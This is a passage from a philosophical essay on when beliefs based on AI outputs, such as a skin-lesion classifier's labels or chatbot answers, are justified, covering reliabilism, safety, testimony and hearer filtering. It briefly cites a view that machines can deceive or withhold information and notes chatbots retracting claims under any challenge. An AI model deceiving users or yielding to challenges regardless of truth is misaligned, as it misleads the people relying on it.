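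This is an instance of the *reference class problem*. A case belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and it is not obvious which rate to apply. Today's label belongs to the class of all the system's labels, 95% of which were right. It is also a "benign" label, and about 97% of those were right on the earlier assumptions. It came from camera B, whose labels were right 68% of the time. She would most like to know how often "benign" labels from camera B are right, but none of these figures measures that.

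A narrower class usually resembles the case more closely but contains fewer tested examples. If the test included only four camera B photographs of hairy forearms and the system got all four right, its success rate for that class would be 100%, but by the reasoning about perfect scores, its true error rate could be as high as 53%. The narrowest class contains only today's photograph. Its success rate is either 100% or 0%, and we can't know which without already knowing whether the label is true.

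In practice, the clinician should probably use the narrowest class that she can recognise, that makes a known difference to accuracy, and that contains enough tested cases. That means camera B. But under this rule, how confident she should be depends on what she knows, whereas process reliabilism was supposed to make justification depend on the process itself, whether or not she knows anything about it.

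### The generality problem

Goldman left open how broadly to define the type of process that has to be reliable. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that this gap is fatal to his theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events that produced her belief happened only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and her process belongs to many types. It is a case of seeing, a case of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and, because windows are solid, a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally an unreliable way to identify trees. Until reliabilists say which type has to be reliable, their theory implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified.

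Conee and Feldman set conditions for a solution. It must be a general rule, so that reliabilists cannot first decide which beliefs are justified and then pick types to match. Its verdicts must be plausible and must depend on reliability. A theory that recognised only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would give good verdicts but would be reliabilist only in name.

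Conee and Feldman then argue that the obvious candidates fail. Everyday types are too broad, since a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about how many leaves it has. With very narrow types, absurd methods count as reliable. Jones thinks nine is the magic number for elms, so he counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look like that, the narrowest type that covers his belief never produces a false belief, yet his reasoning is superstition. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Jones's method is rather like a kind of shortcut that Grote and colleagues mention, in which a network diagnoses disease from notes written in the margins of medical images.

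The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the main replies by what they use to identify the right type. Lyons uses psychology, defining the type by the steps a person's mind follows and the psychological conditions that affect them. On this account, the clinician's belief seems to belong to the same type whichever camera took the photograph, because nothing in her mind changes. Lyons's proposal concerns minds, but the camera might make a difference if the machine's steps count as part of the process, as they must for computational reliabilism.

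Olsson and Jönsson appeal to common sense instead. In Jönsson's experiments, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters had reached them. Asked how the clinician formed her belief, most people would presumably say that she read it off the machine, without mentioning the camera. That description leads to the 95% figure, which is the wrong one for her patient.

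Beebe's proposal does separate the cameras. It keeps dividing a type until no further division would make a statistical difference to how often the beliefs are true. But Dutant and Olsson have objected that the dividing is hard to stop, because some combination of features will usually separate the right labels from the wrong ones. The process then counts as perfectly reliable whenever the label happens to be true. Grote and colleagues report a later proposal, made with machine learning in mind, that measures reliability over cases similar to the one at hand, in a range wide enough that success there is no accident. This gives a sensible answer for camera B if the measure of similarity takes account of the camera, but someone still has to choose the measure.

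Other philosophers reply that the problem is not unique to reliabilism. According to Bishop, it arises for any theory that allows *reflective justification*, in which someone is justified because she knows that she reached her belief by a reliable form of reasoning. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers that process reliabilism faces a version of its own. Both may be right, but Bishop's point is more useful here. The clinician who has read the test result reasons in this way, from the system's record to today's label, so she needs to choose a class whichever theory of justification is correct. Despite the problem, reliabilism remains among the leading theories of justification, according to Beddor (2026) in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*.

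The reliability thesis requires a system to be reliable "for outputs of that kind in those conditions", and whether her belief is justified depends on how we read that phrase. Her belief satisfies the thesis and is justified if the kind is "labels from this system", but not if it is "labels from this system on camera B photographs", because 68% is too low for almost any medical purpose. The second reading is much more plausible, but showing that a belief satisfies it requires evidence that includes results from the conditions in which the person is using the system.

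### Reliable but unsafe

Suppose the clinic replaces camera B, and the success rate is now high for every class anyone can identify. A defender of the safety condition could still object that the clinician does not *know* the lesion is benign, because even a reliable process can produce beliefs that could easily have been false.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, makes this argument about generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images on request. He grants that these systems are generally reliable, in the sense that they are very likely to give accurate answers. His argument runs as follows:

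1. Trusting a source involves relying on it, and it is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome you want could not easily fail to occur.
2. A high success rate does not guarantee this.
3. Knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false.
4. Generative AI could easily give a false answer, even when it gives a true one.
5. So trusting generative AI, with nothing else to support the belief, does not give a person knowledge.

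He supports the second step with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is reliable, but nobody should trust it. He says skydivers carry a second parachute because with two they could not easily end up without one that opens.

The parachute example is less decisive than it looks. Most people would refuse to jump with a 1% chance of dying whether or not the parachute had a flaw, because the stakes are so high. The second parachute also makes the equipment more reliable, since two parachutes that each fail independently once in 100 jumps will both fail about once in 10,000. And if small differences in folding or wind really could stop the flawed parachute from opening, thousands of varied jumps ought to reveal the flaw. A high success rate over varied conditions is therefore some evidence of safety, although the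 two are different properties.

His lottery example is better because it removes the danger. You hold a ticket in a national lottery and believe it has lost, because the odds against it are enormous. The belief is true and almost certain to be true, yet most people would say you don't know that the ticket has lost. You would know if you had read the result in a respected newspaper. Pritchard's explanation is that the ticket would have won if only a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a careful newspaper would not easily print the wrong result. He adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket merely because of the odds.

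The example shows that, for Pritchard, no error rate above zero is low enough by itself. If a newspaper misprints the winning lottery numbers once in 10,000 draws, and each ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, a reader's belief about the numbers is 1,000 times more likely to be false than a ticket-holder's belief that she has lost. Yet the usual verdict is that the reader knows the numbers, while the ticket-holder does not know that she has lost. A developer who made a chatbot's errors as rare as lottery wins would still have to show that those errors could not easily happen.

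This argument does not contradict the reliability thesis, which concerns justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes that most philosophers who added a condition against luck to their accounts of knowledge dropped the requirement of justification. Pritchard's ticket-holder may be entirely justified in believing that her ticket has lost.

### How close an error has to be

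Philosophers usually define "easily" in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone. A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. Vandenburgh applies this to machine learning, where we can at least partly test which errors are nearby.

One way is to change the feature that should matter and keep one that should not. DeGrave and colleagues altered x-rays to pair healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid patients' images, and the detector did worse on them. This suggests that some of its correct diagnoses were unsafe, because it would have diagnosed Covid even if the lungs had been healthy. Similarly, a system that recognises gulls by the water behind them may do very well in the wild, where gulls are usually near water, but still label a warbler photographed at a lake as a gull.

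A network may also respond to an irrelevant feature without harm. In Vandenburgh's example, a model must determine whether *x* is 1, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "yes" if *z* is greater than 0.5. Although *y* affects *z*, the answer is always right. Evidence that a system responds to an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to test it further, but does not by itself show that its outputs are unsafe.

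Safety also depends on where people use a system. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. He compares this with Goldman's well-known case of a driver in an area full of fake barns. The driver happens to look at one of the few real ones, but he does not know that it is a barn, even though his eyesight is as good as ever.

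To explain what makes a SARS patient a close possibility, Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is near enough to matter when its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. This reading fits Vandenburgh's cases, and it makes a correct camera B label clearly unsafe, since about a third of such labels are wrong. It does not fit Pritchard's best case, the lottery. If probability alone makes a possibility near, winning is a very remote possibility, so the ticket-holder's belief counts as safe.

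Both readings of "easily" have problems. If a few falling balls are enough to make an error close, counting errors cannot show that a system is safe. If only probable errors are close, safety amounts to high reliability in the conditions at hand, and Pritchard loses his reason for saying that a very accurate chatbot could never give knowledge. The lottery may also be a poor guide. Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, argues that no reasonable safety account can explain certain lottery cases, so the ticket-holder may lack knowledge for some reason other than a lack of safety.

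Mathematical truths raise another difficulty for safety. If a chatbot guesses that 7,919 is prime and you believe it, your belief could not have been false, because 7,919 is prime in every possible world. The belief therefore seems safe, even though it rests on a guess. One repair is to also consider related beliefs, such as those you would have formed about other numbers. Zhao (2021), in *Knowledge from Falsehood, Ignorance of Necessary Truths, and Safety*, argues that this repair makes the account wrongly deny knowledge to people who reach it by reasoning from a false premise.

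### Human experts and current chatbots

Doctors make mistakes too, so Pritchard's argument might seem to rule out gaining knowledge by trusting them. He answers that human errors are of a different kind. An expert who gets something wrong was at least trying to be accurate, and one who lies is saying what she believes to be false. A chatbot that hallucinates, presenting invented information as fact, shows what Pritchard, following Johan Fredrikzon, calls "epistemic indifference".

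This difference concerns why errors happen, while safety concerns how easily they happen. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, yet people come to know the temperature by reading one. Pritchard himself compares generative AI to a thermometer when he argues that it cannot deserve the kind of trust people place in one another. He also discusses Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well without believing it. Something other than her beliefs keeps her lessons accurate, and Pritchard says that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them.

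Indifference therefore makes a chatbot unsafe only if nothing else keeps its answers true. Pritchard thinks that training makes true answers the default but leaves false ones easy to produce, often in surprising ways. That may be true of some questions and not others. If a chatbot names Paris as the capital of France however the user words the question, it could hardly have been wrong, whereas a tired radiologist looking at a blurred scan easily could have been. If knowledge requires safety, it seems fairer to test each kind of output for safety than to judge all chatbots or all experts together.

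Some of Pritchard's evidence is also too weak for his conclusion. He says that generative AI can describe one image correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to a human, and he cites Su and colleagues (2019). As Vandenburgh describes it, that work found ways to change an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. These were deliberate attacks, and on a different kind of system from generative AI. Vandenburgh argues that such attacks threaten safety only where someone is likely to carry them out, just as visitors to an ordinary zoo can know they are seeing zebras even though someone could paint mules to look like them.

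Pritchard also points out that chatbots usually retract a false claim as soon as a user challenges it, which he takes to show that they were neither confused nor lying. But a system that gave in to every challenge would retract true claims too, so we can learn little from these retractions about how easily it produces false ones.

His strongest evidence is that chatbots invent facts and even sources, and recent work still treats this as an unsolved problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. It warns that their better-organised answers can make hallucinations more convincing, but adds that the same reasoning abilities can help detect or reduce hallucinations in some complex tasks. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026)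 presents hallucination as a continuing obstacle to trust.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further, claiming that better engineering alone cannot solve the problem because language models have no commitments about the world that could be mistaken. A thermometer has no such commitments either, so their absence does not show how often a model's answers will be false. Pritchard gives no error rates for any model. The evidence supports the claim that models of 2025 and 2026 still hallucinate, but not the claim that all their answers are unsafe. To support the second claim, someone would have to measure error rates by kind of question, and these might well differ between drug doses and capital cities.

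Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help, but he objects to believing an answer *only* because the chatbot gave it. Someone who is alert to hallucinations, and who checks the answer and looks for errors in it, can end up with a safe belief. But these precautions are not equally good. If the clinician asks a chatbot for a drug dose and then looks it up in a formulary, her belief rests on the formulary, and the chatbot has only told her what to look up. If she merely reads the answer carefully, she can catch only the errors that are visible in it, and she may miss a wrong dose that is neatly reasoned.

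## Whether the default right to believe speakers extends to machines

Many people accept a chatbot's answer without checking it, much as they would accept directions from a stranger. If people may believe one another by default, as anti-reductionists hold, perhaps they may believe machines by default too. The clinician would then not need the test on 1,000 photographs unless there was some reason for doubt.

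### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Burge's principle in *Content Preservation* (1993) is that a person who understands a claim that a source presents as true is entitled to accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to. An entitlement is a right to hold a belief, even if the believer cannot explain or defend that right. This allows children and animals to have well-founded beliefs even though they do not reflect on them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* points out.

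Burge's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Making an intelligible claim takes reason, so such a claim normally comes from a rational source, or from something that depends on one.
2. Reason is directed at truth, so what a rational source puts forward as true normally is true.
3. A person who understands a claim may therefore presume that it is true, unless something counts against it.

Burge regarded this right as a priori, meaning that it does not depend on hearers having observed that speakers are usually correct. *Cognition through Understanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his collected essays, stresses that beliefs supported in this way can be false and that experience can overturn them.

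The argument concerns rational sources, whether or not they are human, so it may extend to computers. Burge took up this question in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), after a long debate about mathematical proofs that nobody can check by hand. The most famous is the 1976 proof that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, in which a computer checked more than a thousand cases. According to *Warum sollen wir unseren Daten trauen*, a German paper on trust in computer-generated data, Burge distinguished an entitlement to trust such results, which contrary evidence can defeat, from a full justification for claiming to know them. The paper adds that people can, and probably should, strengthen their trust by using more than one computer.

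Burge's argument fits computer proof well, because mathematicians design the program to carry out steps they already accept as valid. It fits the lesion system less well, because a programmer typed the words "benign" and "malignant" in advance, and the screen would show one of these intelligible words even if the network picked labels at random. The words are evidence that a rational person designed the display, but not that reason played any part in choosing this label for this photograph.

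Chatbots are harder to classify because they compose sentences and learned to do so from text that rational people wrote. But a chatbot can state a wrong drug dose as fluently as a right one, so the intelligibility of its answer is a poor sign of truth. Liars are also fluent, but Burge can reply that a lie departs from the purpose of reason and is therefore an exception that needs explaining. A chatbot's invented dose needs no such explanation, because it comes from the same process as the correct ones. Someone could still defend default trust in chatbots on the grounds that they are usually right, but that would be an appeal to their record, which Burge's argument was meant to do without.

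### Evidence for simulations

Some philosophers of science have nonetheless extended entitlements of this kind to computer simulations. On their view, a scientist is already entitled to rely on the theory behind a simulation and on the colleagues who programmed it, so she may accept the simulation's results without first proving that it is reliable.

Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject this. They hold that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, and that without these a simulation risks being little more than speculation. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, gives one reason why entitlement to the theory is not enough. Programmers have to alter the equations considerably and make practical compromises to turn them into a working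 simulation. The simulation can therefore be wrong even if the theory is right, so it needs its own assessment.

Alvarado accepts entitlements in everyday life but thinks science has higher standards. A driver with a green light is entitled to believe that a car on the crossing road will stop at its red light, though she knows nothing about that car or its driver. She would lose the entitlement if she saw the car swerving. But the followers of an oracle could also say that they understand its pronouncements and know of nothing against them. In his view, scientists need better reasons than that for trusting a simulation.

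The traffic example involves more evidence than it seems to, because any experienced driver has watched thousands of cars stop at red lights. The oracle example does not refute Burge either, because if entitlement requires a reliable source, the followers of a bad oracle are not entitled to believe it. However, they cannot tell from their own perspective that the oracle is unreliable. A scientist who has never tested her simulation likewise cannot tell whether it is reliable, and finding out is part of her job.

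Medicine falls somewhere between science and crossing a junction. A sensible division of labour would require whoever puts the lesion system into clinics to supply evidence, engineering checks and theory, while the doctor would need only some reason to think they had done so. She could still accept labels without proving anything herself, but her right to do so would depend on other people's evidence, not on the label being intelligible.

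### Machines as instruments

The lesion system seems more like an instrument, such as a thermometer, than a colleague. Sanford Goldberg (2012) defined an instrument-based belief as one formed by relying on an instrument's "read-out". He argued that testifiers differ from instruments in their responsibility, since people can hold a speaker to account as rational or irrational, careful or careless. When a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer.

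Ernest Sosa's 2006 account, as Iizuka (2024) explains it in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, requires the instrument to be reliable in the situation and the user to have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. The user can get this basis by repeatedly seeing the instrument give good results or by hearing from others that it works. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, adds that Sosa contrasts instruments with the senses, which evolution gave us and which need no such basis. Sosa therefore gives users no default right to believe instruments.

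The clinician meets Sosa's conditions if the system is reliable for her patients, because she has read the test result. The locum may meet them too, since he knows something about how hospitals choose equipment. Neither has to be able to recognise a bad label. Keith Lehrer, as Freiman reports him, also requires the user to be able to defend her acceptance of the output against some possible objections to the instrument and its theory. Lehrer does not specify how much she must know about the inner workings to do this, although that is what matters with an opaque machine.

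Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that Sosa's reliability condition is too strict, because no instrument is perfectly accurate. Every clock is slightly off, so under this condition nobody could justifiably believe that it is 1:55:06. Iizuka replies that people reading a clock normally believe only that it is *about* 1:55, and that they interpret instruments this way all the time. The clinician can similarly read "benign" as "probably benign", or as "labelled benign by a system that was right 95% of the time in its test". These more cautious beliefs are much easier to justify than the belief that the lesion is benign. But she still has to decide whether to believe that it is benign, and the interpretation does not help her tell which labels are wrong.

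### Machines as testifiers

A chatbot answers in sentences, so its output looks more like testimony than a thermometer's reading does. Freiman finds three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count such answers as testimony: a testifier must intend to tell someone something, must be assessable as a responsible agent, and must be the kind of thing one can trust. If machines cannot meet these conditions, greater accuracy will not make them testifiers.

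Billy Wheeler proposed a different criterion in 2020. According to Iizuka, Wheeler counts a machine as a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation, and argues that some machines can. The criterion is meant to separate a source that can choose what to disclose from one that simply registers a temperature. Wheeler does not give such machines default trust. He applies a reliabilist theory of testimony, on which a belief based on a machine's word is justified only if the machine is reliable, so for the user his view hardly differs from the reliability thesis.

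Freiman suggests a separate category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that express a claim, that a machine generates and delivers without direct human involvement, and that strike the recipient as similar to human speech. One example is a navigation system telling a driver in a humanlike voice that road number 31 is closed. The category describes the driver's experience well, but it does not settle when the driver's belief is justified. The last condition may even be misleading on that question, since a more human voice does not make the road report more accurate.

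Iizuka focuses on how the recipient treats an output rather than on the machine itself. A recipient who takes the output at face value regards the machine as a testifier, while one who interprets it regards the machine as an instrument. The same person can do both in one conversation, for example by accepting a chatbot's date for a battle but treating its confident tone as a quirk of the program. This classification fits practice better than putting all machines in one category. It also makes the kind of justification a user needs depend partly on her attitude, although her attitude cannot make an unreliable machine reliable.

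### Outputs as props

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that the outputs of current chatbots have no literal meaning. He reaches this conclusion under each of three families of theories in the philosophy of language. The first holds that words refer to things only through the right causal or social links to them, the second that meaning requires an intention to communicate, and the third that a speaker must be following conventions she could have broken.

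Yet people do learn from chatbots. Mallory argues that they do so by treating outputs as props in a game of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites you to imagine Italy as a boot, and you learn where the town is. Similarly, a user imagines that the chatbot is telling her something and comes away with a belief about the world. Mallory calls this source of knowledge quasi-testimony and compares chatbots with measuring devices and scientific models. He also argues that users need not be deluded. When Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary talked to ELIZA, the early chatbot he wrote, she asked him to leave the room. In Mallory's view, she could have been playing along without believing that the program understood her.

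Mallory separates the question of meaning from that of justification and leaves most of the second to others, noting that different designs deserve different degrees of belief. But his account suggests that a user who goes from imagining a claim to believing it needs some reason to think that the chatbot's outputs follow the facts, just as the boot teaches geography because the coastline really has that shape. If Mallory is right, Burge's argument also fails at its first step, because users only imagine that a chatbot's output is an intelligible claim that someone has put forward as true. This does not affect the lesion system in the same way, because its designers decided what its two labels mean.

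### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fits none of the familiar patterns. He accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting these networks and asks what justifies that trust.

In his view, past success alone cannot justify believing a network's output. Training often produces many networks that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. In some fields, unusual cases are also far more common than a normal distribution would predict, and too varied for any test to cover. Scientists cannot see what general rules a network has learned, so they can't tell which of several high-scoring networks learned good ones, or where a given network will fail.

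Scientists trust a Geiger counter because radiation physically causes its signal, even if they don't understand how. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their lenses magnified, but they could rely on a telescope's physical workings once they had established the conditions in which it worked. Scientists trust a simulation because they know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. Duede argues that a neural network offers neither kind of assurance. Its output comes from a mathematical function, not a direct causal link with the world, and nobody knows which principles, if any, the function embodies.

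The contrast with the telescope is less sharp for the lesion system, because a causal chain also runs from the lesion to the screen. Light from the skin reaches the camera, the camera turns it into numbers, and the numbers determine the label. The more important difference is that successful tests are better evidence about untested cases for a telescope than for the lesion system. A lens that magnifies ten stars properly will almost certainly magnify the eleventh, while a network that labels ten moles correctly may mislabel the eleventh because a ruler is lying next to it. This difference is one of degree, and further testing can reduce it.

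Duede looks to experiments on the networks, including techniques that change an input slightly to see how the output responds. In 2022 he considered these promising but not yet robust. He requires more than a high score from whoever claims that the system is reliable, but he does not require the clinician to sort one label from another.

*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) focuses on responsibility. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they could not check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only because scientists can trust one another in a moral sense. Instruments cannot be trusted in that sense, since a broken thermometer disappoints its user but does not betray her, as a colleague who fabricates data would. A scientist may still use an instrument she does not understand if someone else understands it and answers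 for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can fill this role for an essentially opaque network.

Koskinen considers whether a researcher and her machine could together count as one extended agent, for which the researcher takes responsibility. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human to be able to monitor how the instrument works, which is impossible if the instrument is opaque. Andy Clark drops this requirement, but then the researcher is responsible for something she cannot oversee. Koskinen concludes that the field has no satisfactory account of science that relies on opaque machines. This does not imply that every belief based on such science is unjustified.

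Koskinen's argument depends on how much someone must understand about a thing to be accountable for it. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled explanation of how it steadies mood, yet its manufacturers can answer for the trials, the doses and the warnings. The lesion system's developers could answer for how it behaves without being able to explain why. Koskinen also worries about machines having built-in value judgements that nobody consciously made. Developers can choose, and defend, how many needless biopsies they will accept to avoid missing a cancer. They may not have chosen for the system to do worse on darker skin, but they can test for that, and once they know, they are responsible for selling it anyway. So Koskinen may have shown that nobody understands the machine without showing that nobody is accountable for it.

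### Deferring to a machine as to an expert

Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that the way people rely on experts whose reasoning they do not understand, such as their doctors, can guide the use of opaque AI. People are right to leave their homes when a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane, although they would need years of training to follow her reasoning. AI is most useful where its speed and capacity far exceed ours, but these features often make it opaque. Ross thinks people mostly want transparency as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If they can establish trustworthiness in some other way, using an opaque system may be ethical even where the stakes are high.

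A case Duede discusses suggests an objection. A physicist who cannot follow a proof believes a mathematician's word that the theorem is true, relying on the mathematician's reputation and on peer review. These are good reasons to believe the theorem only because someone has worked through the proof. Duede quotes John Hardwig as saying that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who "possesses the necessary evidence". Other experts can examine an expert's reasons when laypeople cannot, but no one can examine the network's reasons, if it has any.

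Not all expertise is like mathematics, though. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and be unable to say exactly how. Her colleagues trust her largely because biopsies keep proving her right, so the chain ends in outcomes, as it can for the lesion system. Ross's analogy therefore works best for tasks like this one, where the correct answer eventually becomes known, and is much weaker for a forecast that nobody can check for a century. Even with lesions the match is imperfect, because the dermatologist, unlike the system, can reconsider when a colleague points out a hair across the mole.

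The analogy also does not support a default right. Laypeople rely on licences, hospitals and reputations as reasons to think a doctor competent, rather than deferring to anyone who claims to be one. A patient who treated the lesion system the same way would want comparable reasons to think it reliable before believing its labels. Ross also mainly asks when it is ethical to use opaque AI, so we would need a further argument to show that anyone is justified in believing its outputs.

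### If outputs are not testimony

Belief in a machine's output may be justified even if the output is not testimony. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements when no one is. But Freiman notes that she also thinks a traveller who discovers this keeps her basis for believing the announced times. The reliability thesis applies to outputs of any kind, and Sosa's conditions apply to instruments.

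Whether or not the label is testimony, the test report that the clinician read is. An anti-reductionist can say that the clinician is entitled to believe the testers by default, and that their report then supports her belief in the label. Burge's principle fits the report much better than the label, because people wrote the report to tell others what they had found. A seller's interest in a flattering result may still be a reason to doubt the report.

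A critic of machine testimony does lose an easy argument for filters. Some anti-reductionists require hearers to watch speakers for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and someone who counts labels as testimony could extend that requirement to the clinician. The critic, who regards the system as an instrument, cannot do this, since people read thermometers without watching them for signs of bad faith. To show that the clinician needs a filter, the critic would have to argue from a filter's effect on the share of her beliefs that are true.

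## How a hearer's filter works, and whether a reliable source makes it redundant

A critic who says the clinician needs a filter because it would raise the share of her beliefs that are true has to show by how much. Philosophers have described several ways people screen what others tell them, and psychologists have measured how well some of these work. The results are awkward for anyone who requires a filter, because where most speakers tell the truth, a hearer who screens nothing also ends up with mostly true beliefs.

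### What hearers check

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that a hearer should always make some assessment of a speaker's trustworthiness. She rejects the view that hearers may presume it without any assessment, calling that view "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if the speaker makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter, where competence means that if the speaker sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. Because the definition covers only one statement at a time, a hearer can reasonably believe a habitual liar when she can tell that he is being sincere on that occasion.

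To filter what a speaker says, the hearer uses her words, her manner and whatever the hearer already knows about her to build a small psychological theory of why she said it. If a normally reliable friend claims to have seen flying saucers, you wonder whether she is joking, has gone crazy, has fallen for a trick or really saw them, and you believe her only if the last explanation is the best. Usually the process is quicker and largely unconscious, and the hearer assumes the speaker is trustworthy unless something suggests otherwise. Fricker requires this filtering because false statements are common on some subjects, so the mere fact that someone has asserted something is a poor reason to believe it. She also favours the view that knowing something involves being able to defend it.

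Sanford Goldberg argued for a filter in 2007 with the example of Polyanna, which Herbert (2025) discusses at length in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*. Polyanna thinks the best of everyone, and it never occurs to her that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. She believes what Erika tells her and has no reason to doubt it, but she would have believed it just as readily even with an excellent reason for doubt. Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified. He requires "counterfactual sensitivity" to defeaters, meaning that the hearer would respond to a defeater if there were one.

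Goldberg's filter checks whether a statement fits with the hearer's existing beliefs. The check runs unconsciously until there is a conflict, which may prompt conscious thought. The hearer may then reject the statement or give up the older belief. Herbert calls a filter *weak monitoring* if it uses only what is in the hearer's own mind, and *strong monitoring* if it also uses the speaker's voice and behaviour. The clinician could apply weak monitoring to a label by comparing it with what she knows about the patient.

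Graham requires both understanding and filtering, and describes how filtering develops. Very young children believe nearly everything they understand. But if someone calls a cup a dog, a 16-month-old will pay extra attention to the speaker, and an 18-month-old may correct them. By three or four, children are less inclined to believe a hesitant speaker, and they prefer speakers who have been right before. They learn to check a story for consistency later. Adults still believe by default, until a contradiction or a suspicious manner makes them stop and think.

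Graham includes the filter because of his account of biological and social functions. On that account, a thing has a function if an effect of earlier things of its kind explains why the kind still exists. Hearts, for example, exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Similarly, he argues, assertion persists because hearers get true beliefs from it often enough to keep listening, and speakers would have little reason to tell people things if nobody believed them. But "often enough" may be much less than half the time, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although they hardly ever do so. Speakers can also gain by misleading people. Graham therefore thinks that filtering is what makes accepting assertions reliable. He allows that understanding speech might be reliable without filtering, in which case filtering would strengthen an entitlement the hearer already had.

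Sperber et al. (2010) use the term "epistemic vigilance" for a set of mental mechanisms aimed at the risk that other people will misinform us. Some of these may draw on the abilities people use to choose partners for cooperation, such as judging character and watching for cheats. Hearers therefore consider the speaker's interests and past conduct as well as the message. Sperber et al. regard deception as a bigger problem than incompetence, because speakers' interests rarely coincide exactly with those of their hearers. They say that whether a speaker's competence is also worth checking depends on how much effort the check takes and how well it works. Their account mainly explains why people *have* filters, and showing that a belief formed without one is unjustified would take a further argument.

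### What a filter does to the share of truths

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the effect of any such filter. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of true outputs that the hearer accepts, and *f* the share of false outputs that she accepts. Among the outputs she accepts, the share that are true is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The filter's effect is easier to see in odds, the number of true outputs for each false one. Before filtering, the odds are *b* / (1 − *b*), and the filter multiplies them by *t*/*f*. If the hearer rejects outputs at random, *t* equals *f* and the odds stay the same.

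Suppose the clinician has a filter that accepts 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. She keeps 855 of the 950 right labels in the test and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The share of right labels rises from 95% to 98.3%, and the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 57 to 1. But she has set aside 130 labels, 95 of which were right. She should suspend judgement on these or look again. If she instead believed the opposite of each label she rejected, only 890 of her 1,000 beliefs would be true, compared with 950 if she accepted every label.

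A filter this good can be simple. In the earlier example with two cameras, the system made 32 of its 50 errors on the 100 photographs from camera B. A clinician who ignored every camera B label would have kept 882 right labels and 18 wrong ones. Her *t* would be about 0.93 and her *f* 0.36, and 98% of the labels she kept would be right.

A filter's value depends heavily on the source. The table shows the filter with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 applied to 1,000 outputs from sources with different base rates.

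| True before filtering | True among those accepted | False beliefs avoided | True beliefs given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 350 | 50 |
| 75% | 90% | 175 | 75 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 35 | 95 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 7 | 99 |

With a source that is right half the time, the hearer avoids seven false beliefs for each true one she gives up. But with a source that is right 99% of the time, she gives up about 14 true beliefs for each false one she avoids. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much gaining truths matters compared with avoiding errors. Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, argues that people who favour accepting testimony freely should emphasise the strengths of their view more, instead of only defending it against the charge of gullibility. The last row of the table shows one such strength.

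### If most speakers are honest

Herbert argues that reliability cannot be the reason for requiring a filter. A reliabilist who requires one presumably thinks that beliefs formed without it would be unreliable, but a process's reliability depends on where people use it. Eyesight is reliable in daylight and unreliable in thick fog. Similarly, if most of the speakers around you tell the truth, believing them without a filter will give you mostly true beliefs, as long as you understand and remember what they say.

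Herbert compares this with picking marbles. If a jar contains 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones, you will usually pick a red one even blindfolded. Inspecting each marble first would also work, but you don't need to do so to pick red most of the time. Herbert does not deny that people monitor speakers, but compares this monitoring to the odd faces people often make when opening a tight jar, which they don't need to make to open it.

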